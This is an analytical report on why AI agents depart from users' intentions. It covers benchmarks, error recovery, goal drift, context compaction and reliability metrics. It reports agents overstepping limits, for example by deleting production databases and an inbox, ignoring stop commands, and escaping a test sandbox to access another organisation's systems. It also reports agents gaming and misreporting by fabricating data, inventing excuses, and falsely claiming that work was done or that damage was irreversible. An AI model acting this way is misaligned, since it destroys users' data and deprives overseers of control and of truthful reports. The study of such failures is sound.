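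Agents can also cause harm while keeping to their own assignments. In a revised version of the incident test, Kanchi added software that refused any action on an incident belonging to the other agent. This stopped the interference, and in the two worst-affected models, the number of runs in which the other agent missed its deadline fell from 15 and 14 out of 40 to zero. Because the software only blocked actions on the other agent's incident, agents could still exaggerate the severity of their own to jump the queue, and a few did.

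These results apply only loosely to the supplier agent, which has no rival. Its mail tool might offer "all suppliers" as a ready-made group of recipients. Kanchi's second row suggests that an agent with nothing to gain might ignore that option. But the supplier agent also has an unclear instruction, and the word "everyone" could give it a reason to email the whole group, whereas Kanchi's agents had no reason to use the option they were given.

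### Whether the scores are fair

If a benchmark hides a limit and then penalises an agent for crossing it, the score arguably measures the instructions much more than the agent, because an agent cannot knowingly obey a rule it has not been told. This objection applies most clearly to the missing-limit condition of *AM-Bench*, where nobody answered the agent's questions.

A common argument is that an agent people trust to act for them should be able to respect unstated limits the way people do. For example, a neighbour who agrees to water the plants doesn't read the diary on the desk, even though nobody mentioned it. People infer such limits from the purpose of a request, and they ask when they are unsure.

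AuthorizationBench gives agents a fairer chance to work out an unstated limit. It is still partly open to the objection that agents can't be expected to respect a limit they can't see, because Zhang and colleagues made sure that nothing the agent saw would reveal it. But the simulated user would explain what it wanted if the agent asked, and the limits came from real cases in which someone thought an agent had gone too far. The agents stayed within the limits in about four runs out of five, so most of the limits must have been possible to guess.

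Whether an agent has overstepped is sometimes debatable. In one task, a performer asked an AI agent to send show dates to a booking agent. The AI also sent the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. A human reviewer thought this went beyond the request, while the AI judge thought the extra details were harmless context. The two disagreed on only 3 of the 100 runs they both assessed, but a single reviewer's judgements can't show how widely people would agree. Zhang and colleagues also compared models only with one another, so it is unclear how often a human assistant would overstep on the same tasks.

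The objection also has some force in the other cases. In UnderSpecBench, an agent told to delete "the old one" could not know which branch the user meant, though it could have stopped or asked. Nobody told Claude Haiku 4.5 to leave forms alone, but it hardly needed a rule to know that it had not seen a suspect. The objection applies least to Kanchi's experiment, because the agents had been told in writing which release was theirs.

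How much the objection matters depends on what the score is for. It is a good reason not to rank models by how well they guess hidden rules or blame them for guessing wrong. But a deployer mainly wants to know how agents will behave under the instructions people actually write, which often leave limits out. If adding one sentence would prevent the overstepping, a test that always includes that sentence will miss the problem, as step 6 predicts.

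The objection is stronger against step 4, the claim that agents often depart from what the deployer wanted. Breaking a benchmark's hidden rule is evidence for that claim only if real deployers would have wanted the rule. Breaking limits drawn from documented complaints, like those in AuthorizationBench, is therefore better evidence than breaking limits invented for a test.

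## What agents do after an action fails

The mail system rejected the supplier agent's email because it allowed at most 100 recipients at a time. This limit conflicted with the instruction to send everyone the new list, and the manager had not written what to do in that case. People who set tasks usually describe the result they want and leave out the obstacles, which they often can't foresee, so an error can create an instruction gap even in a task that began with complete instructions. The error message rarely closes the gap, because at best it shows why the action failed, not whether the manager would prefer a late email, a different email or none at all.

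### Ways to respond to an error

An agent can respond to a failed action in at least seven ways, and it may try several of them in one run.

| Response | What the supplier agent might do |
|---|---|
| Retry | Send the same email again |
| Diagnose | Look up the mail system's rules to find out why it has a cap |
| Substitute another method | Split the addresses into three batches |
| Widen the task | Change the mail system's settings to raise the cap |
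| Invent a result | Tell the manager that the email went out |
| Report | Tell the manager about the rejection and ask what to do |
| Stop | End the run without sending or reporting anything |

Retrying works well when a network fault clears up in a second, but it doesn't help with a fixed limit. It can also do harm if an email to suppliers was sent and only the confirmation failed, because the suppliers then receive it twice. Diagnosing the failure is usually safe as long as the agent only reads information.

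When an agent substitutes a method or widens the task, it makes a new decision for the user, who may have wanted only a diagnosis. *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, an unconfirmed complaint to the hosting company Railway by johanstivenrengifo, describes an agent that was asked to analyse a connection error and deleted the database and set up an empty one.

Agents sometimes invent results. Anthropic found that flaws in some of Claude Mythos 5's training tasks made the intended solution unavailable. The model tried various undesirable ways to finish these tasks, including fabricating data. It rarely excused such behaviour on the grounds that it was in a simulation, doing so in about 0.025% of training episodes.

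An agent can also be dishonest when it stops. An automated classifier flagged roughly 2% to 3% of the same model's training episodes because the model had argued its way around a constraint. In 18.6% of the flagged episodes, it had made up an excuse to give up, for example by declaring a task impossible after having second thoughts about whether it was. In another 10.5%, it had explained away a failure, for example by dismissing a failing test as an unrelated glitch. A user who reads such a report learns that something went wrong but is misled about what it was.

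### How often agents recover unaided

The best evidence on ordinary errors comes from Duan and colleagues' October 2026 study of 1,259 recorded runs. In 986 runs, agents used desktop and browser applications by mouse and keyboard. In the other 273, an agent carried out tasks on websites. The researchers looked for errors that the agents had made in the normal course of work, rather than causing errors on purpose as fault-injection tests do.

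An error here means any incorrect state that may lead to failure, including a rejected action, a misread requirement, an unsupported assumption or a repeated action that makes no progress. Two language models labelled each run independently. Three researchers then checked every label, and they went through the whole run again when the two models disagreed.

For each error, the labels mark where it began, where the agent first showed that it had noticed (if it did), and where it had fixed the problem. In one flight search, the agent clicked on the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3 and typed "SEA" there at step 4. It noticed at step 5 and reopened the airline's site at step 8. An agent counts as recovered once it removes the local obstacle, even if it later fails the task.

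| Model and type of task | Errors | Recovered unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 588 | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 343 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 271 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5, websites | 201 | 32.8% |
| All | 1,403 | 51.7% |

Sonnet 4.5 kept its lead of about 20 points over the older Claude model on tasks where all three desktop agents made errors, so easier tasks don't fully explain the gap. The low figure for websites is harder to interpret because the model, the harness and the tasks all differed. The website records also contained no screenshots, so the researchers had less evidence to confirm a recovery.

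Most recoveries were quick. The median was two steps on the desktop and three on websites, although the slowest took 78 and 48 steps respectively. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent never showed that it had noticed anything wrong. For example, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages without learning anything new, and then choose the right product.

The agents did not recover from the other 678 errors. Duan and colleagues don't sort these by type, so we can't tell from their results whether agents miss wrong assumptions more often than wrong clicks. It seems likely, because a wrong click is usually visible on the next screen, while a misread request may not cause any visible error.

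Once an agent had recovered from an error, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type in that run, compared with 47.5% of later errors of other types. The researchers think agents reuse what worked the first time. The difference could also arise because some types of error are easier to fix, as the 76.0% includes only types the agent had already fixed once.

Recovering from only some errors did little to help agents complete the task. Among 727 runs with at least one error, agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from only some and 20.6% where they recovered from none.

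### When a person should step in

Duan and colleagues conclude that people should help only with errors the agent is unlikely to fix itself. A supervisor who stepped in immediately would often interrupt an agent that was about to fix the error.

How long it makes sense to wait also depends on the harm that could occur in the meantime. Let *p* be the probability that the agent recovers unaided, *I* the cost of interrupting it and *H* the harm if nobody fixes the error. If an interruption always fixes the error, waiting is cheaper on average when

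(1 − *p*)*H* < *I*

When the chance of recovery is *p* = 0.55, about the average for the desktop tasks, waiting is worthwhile only if the harm would be less than about 2.2 times as bad as an interruption. Text in the wrong search box probably meets that condition. If the harm would be 1,000 times as bad, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of recovery is above 99.9%, and no agent in the study came close to that.

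The chance of recovery differs from error to error, so the researchers also built a program, ReCoF, to predict it from the task and up to five recent steps. Depending on the model, ReCoF identified 59% to 75% of the errors from which the agent did not recover, and about 70% of its predictions of failure were correct. Asking a language model directly identified only 44% to 57% of these errors. However, the researchers told ReCoF at which step the error had occurred, which a live monitor would have to detect. They also didn't test interrupting an agent, so their results don't show how much a well-timed interruption would help.

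A more important limitation for the reliability of agents is that the labels don't record whether the user would have allowed the alternative path an agent found. The agent counts as having recovered if the path is valid. If the supplier agent split its email into three batches, it would probably count as having recovered from the rejection. The 51.7% therefore measures progress towards completion, and some of those recoveries may have broken a limit.

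### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database in nine seconds, as the company's founder, Jer Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a small problem with login credentials that did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the company's data.

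To delete the volume, the agent needed an access token, a kind of password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed the holder to delete data. The agent sent a single command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live data that PocketOS's customers were using.

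The agent later said it had assumed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. Its rules prohibited guessing, and they also prohibited running destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume is not a git command, so the second rule didn't literally apply, though whoever wrote it would surely have wanted to protect the database too.

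This makes the case hard to classify by the one-sentence test. A more specific sentence, such as "use only the credentials provided for this task", might have prevented the deletion. But the agent had already ignored the general rule against guessing, so one more rule may not have helped.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "violated every principle I was given". This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a model writes such explanations after the event and the question may suggest the answer. Anthropic encountered this problem when it investigated a different incident. Claude Opus 4.7 answered yes in 75% of samples when asked whether it was authorised to access a certain system. When then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, it answered every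 time that its actions were not permitted.

PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. The next day, a Saturday, renters arrived to pick up cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane blamed Railway as well as Cursor, because Railway's tokens gave too much access and it stored backups on the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's version and disputes part of this. Narrower tokens were available, though Abdelwahab admits that the easiest choice gave more access than the work required. Railway also kept backups elsewhere and later recovered all the data. Crane and Railway both have reputations to protect, but they agree on the command, the token and the lack of any confirmation.

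Abdelwahab adds that anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used Railway's API, which had no such delay. Railway has since added one (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026).

Step 5 of the argument, that people find departures late, played little part here. Crane complained to Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the data was already gone, and early discovery helps only if there is still something to stop or undo.

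### The Replit deletion

A similar case from July 2025 involved an earlier generation of agents. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app on Replit, a platform with its own coding agent. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that after nine days of work on a front end for a database of business contacts, Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code. The agent then deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

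What went wrong first is less clear than in the PocketOS case. The agent said that it had "panicked", which is how a person might describe such a mistake but doesn't explain much about what the software was responding to. The instructions were much clearer. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. SFist (2025) quotes the agent's admission that it had also disregarded a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". Unless those instructions had dropped out of the model's context, the deletion was disobedience rather than default behaviour.

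Lemkin said that after the deletion, the agent fabricated reports and user data. It also told him that the deletion could not be undone, but The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation describes a rollback feature that covers database changes. According to the engineer Vanlightly, Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data.

SFist describes the false reports as an attempted cover-up. A cover-up requires an intention to deceive, but the agent may have produced plausible statements without checking them. Either way, if Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that he could still recover.

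### A run that could not end

An agent can stop working on an impossible task only if its harness lets it. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four security incidents describes a run from January in which the harness did not let the agent stop. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was taking a security test in which it had to retrieve secret information from a target machine. The model accidentally gave the target a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which cut off the target and made the task impossible.

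The model recognised this and used a command to abort the task, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness. The model tried to give up seven more times, but the harness kept calling it. It looked for other ways to reach the target and eventually got onto the open internet, which the test should have blocked, and gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* also notes that the run ended only when the model had used up its text budget.

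A simple calculation shows why a broken exit is so risky. Suppose an agent chooses to stop in 90% of calls, independently each time. With a working exit, it will probably stop at the first call. If the harness ignores the exit and makes 20 calls, the probability that the agent does something else at least once is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Even a strong tendency to stop gives little protection when stopping has no effect. A test that measured only what this agent had done by the end would not show that its first response to the fault was sensible.

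The broken exit only partly excuses what followed, because the model could have kept repeating that the task was impossible until the budget ran out. Instead it treated the systems it found as part of the exercise, and it raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else in only 1% of its recorded reasoning. Even so, Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the other three, largely because the model tried to stop. Anthropic has not yet investigated this run as closely as the others.

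The case also supports step 5 more strongly than the PocketOS deletion does. The run took place in January, and Anthropic found it in August, after an earlier search of about 141,000 records missed it.

### Useful recovery and harmful substitution

Despite these incidents, requiring agents to stop at every error would interrupt too much work. At least 727 of the 1,259 runs in the study by Duan and colleagues contained an error, so an agent with that rule would have halted in more than half of them, often over a misplaced click that it could fix in two steps. Abdelwahab writes that an agent that makes a mistake "tends to keep going", whereas a person stops and asks for help. That fits the PocketOS case, but agents also made all 725 of their recoveries by continuing after an error.

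One difference between a useful recovery and a harmful one is whether the user can reverse it. A user can easily undo typing in the wrong box, but not an email to 260 companies. Agents can misjudge this in either direction. The PocketOS agent apparently thought it was deleting something unimportant, and the Replit agent said a reversible deletion was permanent. Making actions reversible at the system level, as Railway now does, is therefore safer than relying on the agent to know which ones are.

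The scope of the task also matters, and an agent can often check whether an action is within it more easily than it can predict the action's effects. An agent may not know what a deletion will do, but it can tell that a token came from a file unrelated to its task. But an obstacle can be either a fault or a rule. A server that times out is broken, and trying another route is helpful. A cap of 100 recipients may be there to prevent mass mailings, in which case working around it defeats its purpose. Mismatched credentials could mean that someone mistyped them or that the agent isn't supposed to have access.

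A clearly stated rule can change an agent's behaviour considerably. Anthropic replayed part of the incident in which Opus 4.7 had reached a real company's system. The model continued to engage with the system in about 69% of unaltered replays. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed this rate (67%). A notice on the system that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and nearly all of that engagement was only reading. A forceful note in the user's turn reduced it to zero. These results cover one model in one incident, but they suggest that telling an agent what it may not do works better than hinting that its actions have real consequences.

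Newer models may also be less likely to try to get around a barrier. Anthropic built simulated coding and data tasks that an agent could not complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to do so in 70% of runs, Opus 4.6 in 56%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The exact rates depend on an automated tester that tries to provoke misbehaviour, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating behaviour in ordinary use.

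When an agent works around a failed action, it also matters that it tells the user what it did. As with a guess about an unclear instruction, telling the user helps only while they can still act on it. If an agent writes "I used last month's exchange rates because this month's file wouldn't open", the user can easily correct the substitution.

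## How activity that looks like progress drifts from the goal

An agent that works around an error keeps adding to its log, and a long log is easy to mistake for progress. Activity is anything the agent does, such as a search, an edit or a message, and it counts as progress only if it leaves less to do before the work is finished and within its limits. The o3 agent that wrote pseudocode about ant colonies was very active but made no progress, because it had no task.

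An agent drifts when it spends more and more of its steps on something other than the goal the user gave it. This differs from a single error, such as deleting the wrong row and then carrying on with the job. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that drift is harder to detect and correct than simple errors or repeated actions because it "emerges gradually from locally plausible actions".

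### One morning's log

Suppose the office manager asks the supplier agent: "Find out why twelve of the March invoices don't match our orders. Don't contact the suppliers." The agent then produces this log.

| Time | What the agent does | Why it looks sensible |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Opens two of the twelve invoices and finds that both suppliers appear twice in the supplier list | It is looking for a cause |
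| 9:10 | Writes "Cause: duplicate records" | The explanation fits both cases |
| 9:30 | Merges the duplicates | The invoices should now match |
| 10:00 | Writes a script to standardise all 340 records | This prevents new duplicates |
| 10:40 | Compacts its context to "Goal: clean up supplier records. 214 of 340 done" | This describes the last hour accurately |
| 11:15 | Emails 31 suppliers to ask for missing tax numbers | Complete records are easier to match |
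| 11:50 | Saves a note: "March mismatches came from duplicate records" | It will save time next month |
| 12:00 | Reports "All 340 records standardised, all format checks pass" | The report is true |

The other ten mismatches came from a price rise, which the agent would have found by opening a third invoice. The manager still has no answer, and 31 suppliers have received an email that the manager had ruled out.

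At 9:10 the model made its first mistake by treating a guess based on two cases as established and building all its later work on it. The model that bought grey curtains in the simulated web shop made the same mistake. By 10:00 the intermediate aim of tidying the records had replaced the goal of explaining the mismatches. A count such as "214 of 340" reinforces the new aim because it gives the model an obvious next step.

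Compaction then removed both the original question and the ban on contacting suppliers from the context, so the model could no longer see the rule that the 11:15 email broke. Because of the saved note, the agent may repeat the mistake in April and start by merging duplicates without opening any invoices.

There is less evidence for this last mechanism than for the others. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a mild case in which ChatGPT began addressing users by first names it had inferred from earlier conversations, even when they had turned memory off. The case shows retained material affecting later behaviour, but not a false note misdirecting a task.

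### How small departures add up

Suppose an agent makes 200 decisions in a run, and each has a 0.5% chance of being a departure from the goal that the agent never corrects. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one such departure is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Over 20 decisions, the chance is only about 10%, so a deployer who tested short tasks could easily overestimate how well the agent will do on long ones.

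Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, quotes a harsher version from former OpenAI engineer Shyamal Anadkat, who says that a system with 95% accuracy on each step "becomes chaotic" over 20 steps. On the same assumption, such a system gets all 20 steps right only 36% of the time. But agents fix many of their own mistakes (about half in the study by Duan and colleagues), so the calculation above counts only uncorrected departures.

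Treating departures as independent is a simplification, because one departure can make the next more likely. If one run in twenty starts from a false premise that makes 10% of its decisions depart from the goal, and the other nineteen runs have no departures, the average is still 0.5% per decision. But only about 5% of runs contain a departure, and those runs average twenty each. When departures cluster like this, a calculation that assumes independence overstates how many runs go wrong and understates how badly they do.

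The chance of a departure can also rise during a run. If it climbs steadily from zero to 1% over the 200 decisions, the overall risk is still about 63%. But a deployer who measured only the first 20 decisions would find a rate of about 0.05% and predict a risk of under 10% for the whole run.

### Experiments on goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment portfolio. The system prompt set one goal, either maximising profits or minimising emissions, and the available stocks forced a choice between the two. The agents then received news articles and emails from staff and investors in favour of the other goal, but no order to change.

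The main drift score compares how much of its budget the agent invested in line with its goal with and without this pressure:

drift = share without pressure − share under pressure

An agent that invests 80% of its budget in line with its goal without pressure and 60% under pressure gets a drift score of 0.2. With a prompt that only stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was emissions. An emphatic reminder that this was the agent's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift, so much of it was a default by the one-sentence test. The plain prompt hadn't explained how to weigh investors' wishes, and a human fund manager might well have listened to them too.

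In another version of the test, closer to the supplier agent's situation, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily so that it could cut emissions later, and then switch back. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted, even with the emphatic prompt. They drifted more by failing to sell their old stocks than by buying the wrong new ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best and never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs.

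To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues also replaced the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length. Most agents then drifted much less, so distance from the original instruction explains little. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with noise, drift increased as the examples accumulated. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of behaviour already in their context, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

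*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. These models showed almost no drift over 30 steps under pressure, though the prompt was also more explicit than the original. Each model then took over a run in which the older GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

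In a harder version with a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they had inherited. The same model behaved differently depending on the history it received, which is direct evidence against treating decisions as independent. In the pressure test, that history came from a single run by GPT-4o mini, so the ranking of the models is less certain. Still, a deployer could create the same situation by switching models halfway through a job.

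*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 on twelve coding tasks per run, with ten runs per condition. Each model worked under a standing rule that favoured one value over another. In one condition, the rule was to save time by skipping a repeated security check, while the code contained comments in favour of the check. GPT-5 mini obeyed the rule at first but broke it in every run by the ninth task. The other two models rarely broke it.

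The agents drifted mostly towards security and privacy. Grok was an exception, as comments led it to export user records without anonymising them. Some of this drift might be good judgement, since several comments supposedly came from security reviewers or auditors, and a careful programmer would at least have asked about them. But an agent that silently overrides its instructions is hard to rely on even when it has a decent reason, and an attacker could write the same comments.

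The trading tests suggest that newer agents keep to a clearly stated goal much better than older ones, but this helps only while the goal and its limits are still in the context.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent running on OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. According to her post, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, she added "don't action until I tell you to". Goldman reports that the routine had worked for weeks in a test inbox. In her real inbox, the agent started deleting emails.

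Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. Yue sent four messages, the last of them "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on, and one of its commands included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue had to run to her computer to stop it.

Yue says the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction to wait. This is plausible, but it is her own diagnosis. Another user suggested that the agent might have had standing instructions to be proactive. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue replies that she had deleted all the ones she could find beforehand but might have missed something, and that she hadn't figured that part out. The lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored four new messages. The harness may have held them back until the current work finished, but this is a guess.

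Accounts of the damage differ too. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Wang, Zhu and colleagues put the loss at more than 200 emails. The AI Incident Database, in its title for *Incident 1542*, says only that the agent "reportedly tried" to delete them.

If Yue is right about compaction, her case supports step 6 of the argument, that ordinary tests overstate reliability. The test used the right instruction and kind of task, but the test inbox was too small to fill the context window. Weeks of good behaviour there therefore gave no evidence of how the agent would behave once it had to summarise its own instructions.

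### What compaction drops

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Yue's situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, the researchers sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 of them.

The summary omitted the rule in 75 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule (8%). Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have remained because a summary can also change the task. In one session, the summary changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam.

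In a broader test, summaries kept only 17% of such limits on average, but most of the models that wrote them were fairly small. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that some stronger models do better. In its test, agents rebuilt existing programs under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73, although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints to keep.

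The losses add up because each summary builds on the one before. On average, the first summary in a run was missing 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Nothing in the run restores a lost rule, whereas an agent that forgets what it was building can reread its files.

Salle and colleagues found the same pattern in 44 real coding sessions, in which users had stated 269 requirements and limits. The next summary dropped 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. It rarely needs a limit to continue, but without one it may do the work incorrectly.

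However, an agent that drops a rule doesn't necessarily break it. In the program-building runs, agents began to cheat before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain when the cheating started. An agent that is already cheating may also be less likely to restate the rule, in which case the cheating would cause the loss. The inbox experiment is better evidence that losing a rule leads to harm, but it tested one weaker model on one task.

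### Which departures people notice

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how agents had carried out a task. They found 6,623 instances and sorted them into 23 types. The most common, at 15.4%, was an agent that kept running without making progress. Breaking an explicit instruction came next (13.0%), followed by departing from the expected or agreed procedure (11.5%).

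The researchers then asked 73 experienced users to read short scenarios and rate how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. The failures that users rated as more serious tended to be those they expected to be harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). These included bypassing security controls, taking a consequential step without asking, and misreporting what the agent had done. The failures users had experienced most often tend to be visible in the agent's replies, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong (15 of 17 raters) and flattery (13 of 16).

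These are opinions about scenarios from only 14 to 17 raters for each type, and they don't measure how often people catch a failure. Users who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than users who only thought it plausible. That could be because experience teaches people what to look for, or because people know only about the failures they noticed.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues classified 695 publicly documented incidents, some under several headings. In 152 of them, nobody noticed the error before it affected other people or later steps. In one of these, an agent on the app-building platform Lovable wrote an access check that blocked authorised users and admitted unauthorised ones. More than 170 apps went live with the flaw.

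Another 56 incidents involved behaviour that drifted over repeated interactions. In one, a Claude agent ran an office vending business for three weeks, and customers talked it into discounts and free goods until the business went broke. Each concession may have looked like good customer service, and the losses became visible only when they were added up.

The kind of failure also varied with how much the agent did on its own. Among the 242 incidents in which the agent took the lead, 22% involved a failure that people could see but had no time to stop, compared with 1% of the 453 in which a person was involved at each step. Unnoticed errors were less common where the agent took the lead (16% compared with 25%). These counts describe reported cases, not how often such failures happen.

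This evidence only partly supports step 5, the claim that people find departures late. Some departures are obvious at once, and when agents act fast, having too little time to respond may be as much of a problem as not noticing. But both studies include only failures that someone noticed and reported. Any such collection would have lacked the false police tip for the ten weeks before Anthropic found it, and would never include drift that nobody notices.

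### Why good reports and passing checks hide drift

The supplier agent's noon report contained no false statements, but it was about the wrong work. A model writes its report from the context it has. If that context has shifted from the original question to tidying records, the model will report on the tidying. The manager sees a large number and a clean result, and may not immediately remember that the question was about twelve invoices. Better writing makes this worse because it makes the report more convincing.

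Checks have a similar weakness because they usually test the product rather than how the agent made it. The supplier agent passed its format checks because it had chosen ones that fitted its new aim. Even independent tests can fail to show that an agent has lost a rule it was given. When Salle and colleagues varied how early compaction began, the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed, even though the summaries were dropping the rules.

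Agents sometimes give false reports of their own work. Among the complaints that Mittal and colleagues collected, 10.3% were about agents that misreported their actions. In one case, an agent said it had updated all 15 files, but the user found that it had left one unchanged. The 10.3% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often agents give false reports.

To work out how far to trust a report of completion, a deployer needs two rates from its own tasks. Let *q* be the share of tasks that the agent leaves unfinished, and *f* the share of those that it nevertheless reports as finished. If it also reports every finished task correctly, the share of its completion reports that are false is

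*qf* / (1 − *q* + *qf*)

With *q* = 20% and *f* = 25%, about 6% of the completion reports are false. Anthropic's figures on Claude Mythos 5 imply that the model explained away a failure in roughly 0.2% to 0.3% of all training episodes. Those figures cover only one model's training tasks, and explaining away a failing test is not quite the same as reporting unfinished work as done.

One simple way to detect drift is to ask the agent what its goal is, and this worked fairly well for the models that Arike and colleagues studied. At the end of one test, GPT-4o mini, which drifted most, stated a wrong goal in a large majority of runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. The answer may be less informative with newer models. Several that Menon and colleagues tested could identify the right goal while their portfolios still served the wrong one, so the deployer would have to look at the portfolio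 itself.

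## How to measure reliability when instructions have gaps

Most tests of agents report average success, the share of all runs in which the agent did the job. An average can hide large differences in reliability. Suppose agents A and B each attempt three office tasks three times, and each succeeds in three of the nine runs. A succeeds once on every task, while B succeeds all three times on one task, a supplier list, and never on the other two. A manager could give B the supplier list without much worry, but would have to check everything A did.

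### Success in at least one run and in every run

Testers use two measures to tell such agents apart. Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* runs on the same task succeeds, and pass*ᵏ* is the probability that all *k* succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

pass*ᵏ* = *pᵏ*

If an agent succeeds at a task 80% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 99.2% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (pass@3) but only a 51.2% chance of succeeding in all three (pass³).

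A tester doesn't know *p* and has to estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. If *s* of *n* runs succeeded, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* runs out of *n*, the estimates are

pass@*k* ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *s*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass*ᵏ* ≈ C(*s*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Suppose the supplier agent succeeded in three of five runs. The five runs form ten possible pairs. One pair contains only failures and three contain only successes, so the estimate is 90% for pass@2 and 30% for pass².

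Pass@*k* suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep the best, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. It is a poor measure for an agent that sends emails, because nobody can take back the wrong ones. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines reliability as success that an agent can reproduce over repeated runs. Published results often don't show whether an agent can do this. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many papers report only first-attempt success, often from a single run.

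When an agent attempts each task exactly *k* times, the difference between the two measures is the share of tasks it gets right on some attempts and wrong on others. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored the same on both measures in the "C-stop" category, so its attempts at each task either all succeeded or all failed. In the "B-divert" category, 11 of the 13 agents didn't get any task right on all three attempts.

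### Repeated runs in AM-Bench

Huang and colleagues ran every combination of task, wording, model and harness three times. The table compares results under complete instructions with the average result across the six unclear versions. Success again requires both completion and compliance.

| Instructions | Average success | Success in at least one of three runs | Success in all three |
|---|---|---|---|
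| Complete | 76.5% | 85.0% | 67.0% |
| Unclear | 19.7% | 30.7% | 9.8% |

Of the combinations that succeeded at least once, 79% succeeded every time when instructions were complete, compared with only 32% when they were unclear. Gaps made success less repeatable as well as rarer, so a deployer who has seen an agent handle an unclear request well once should not assume it will do so again.

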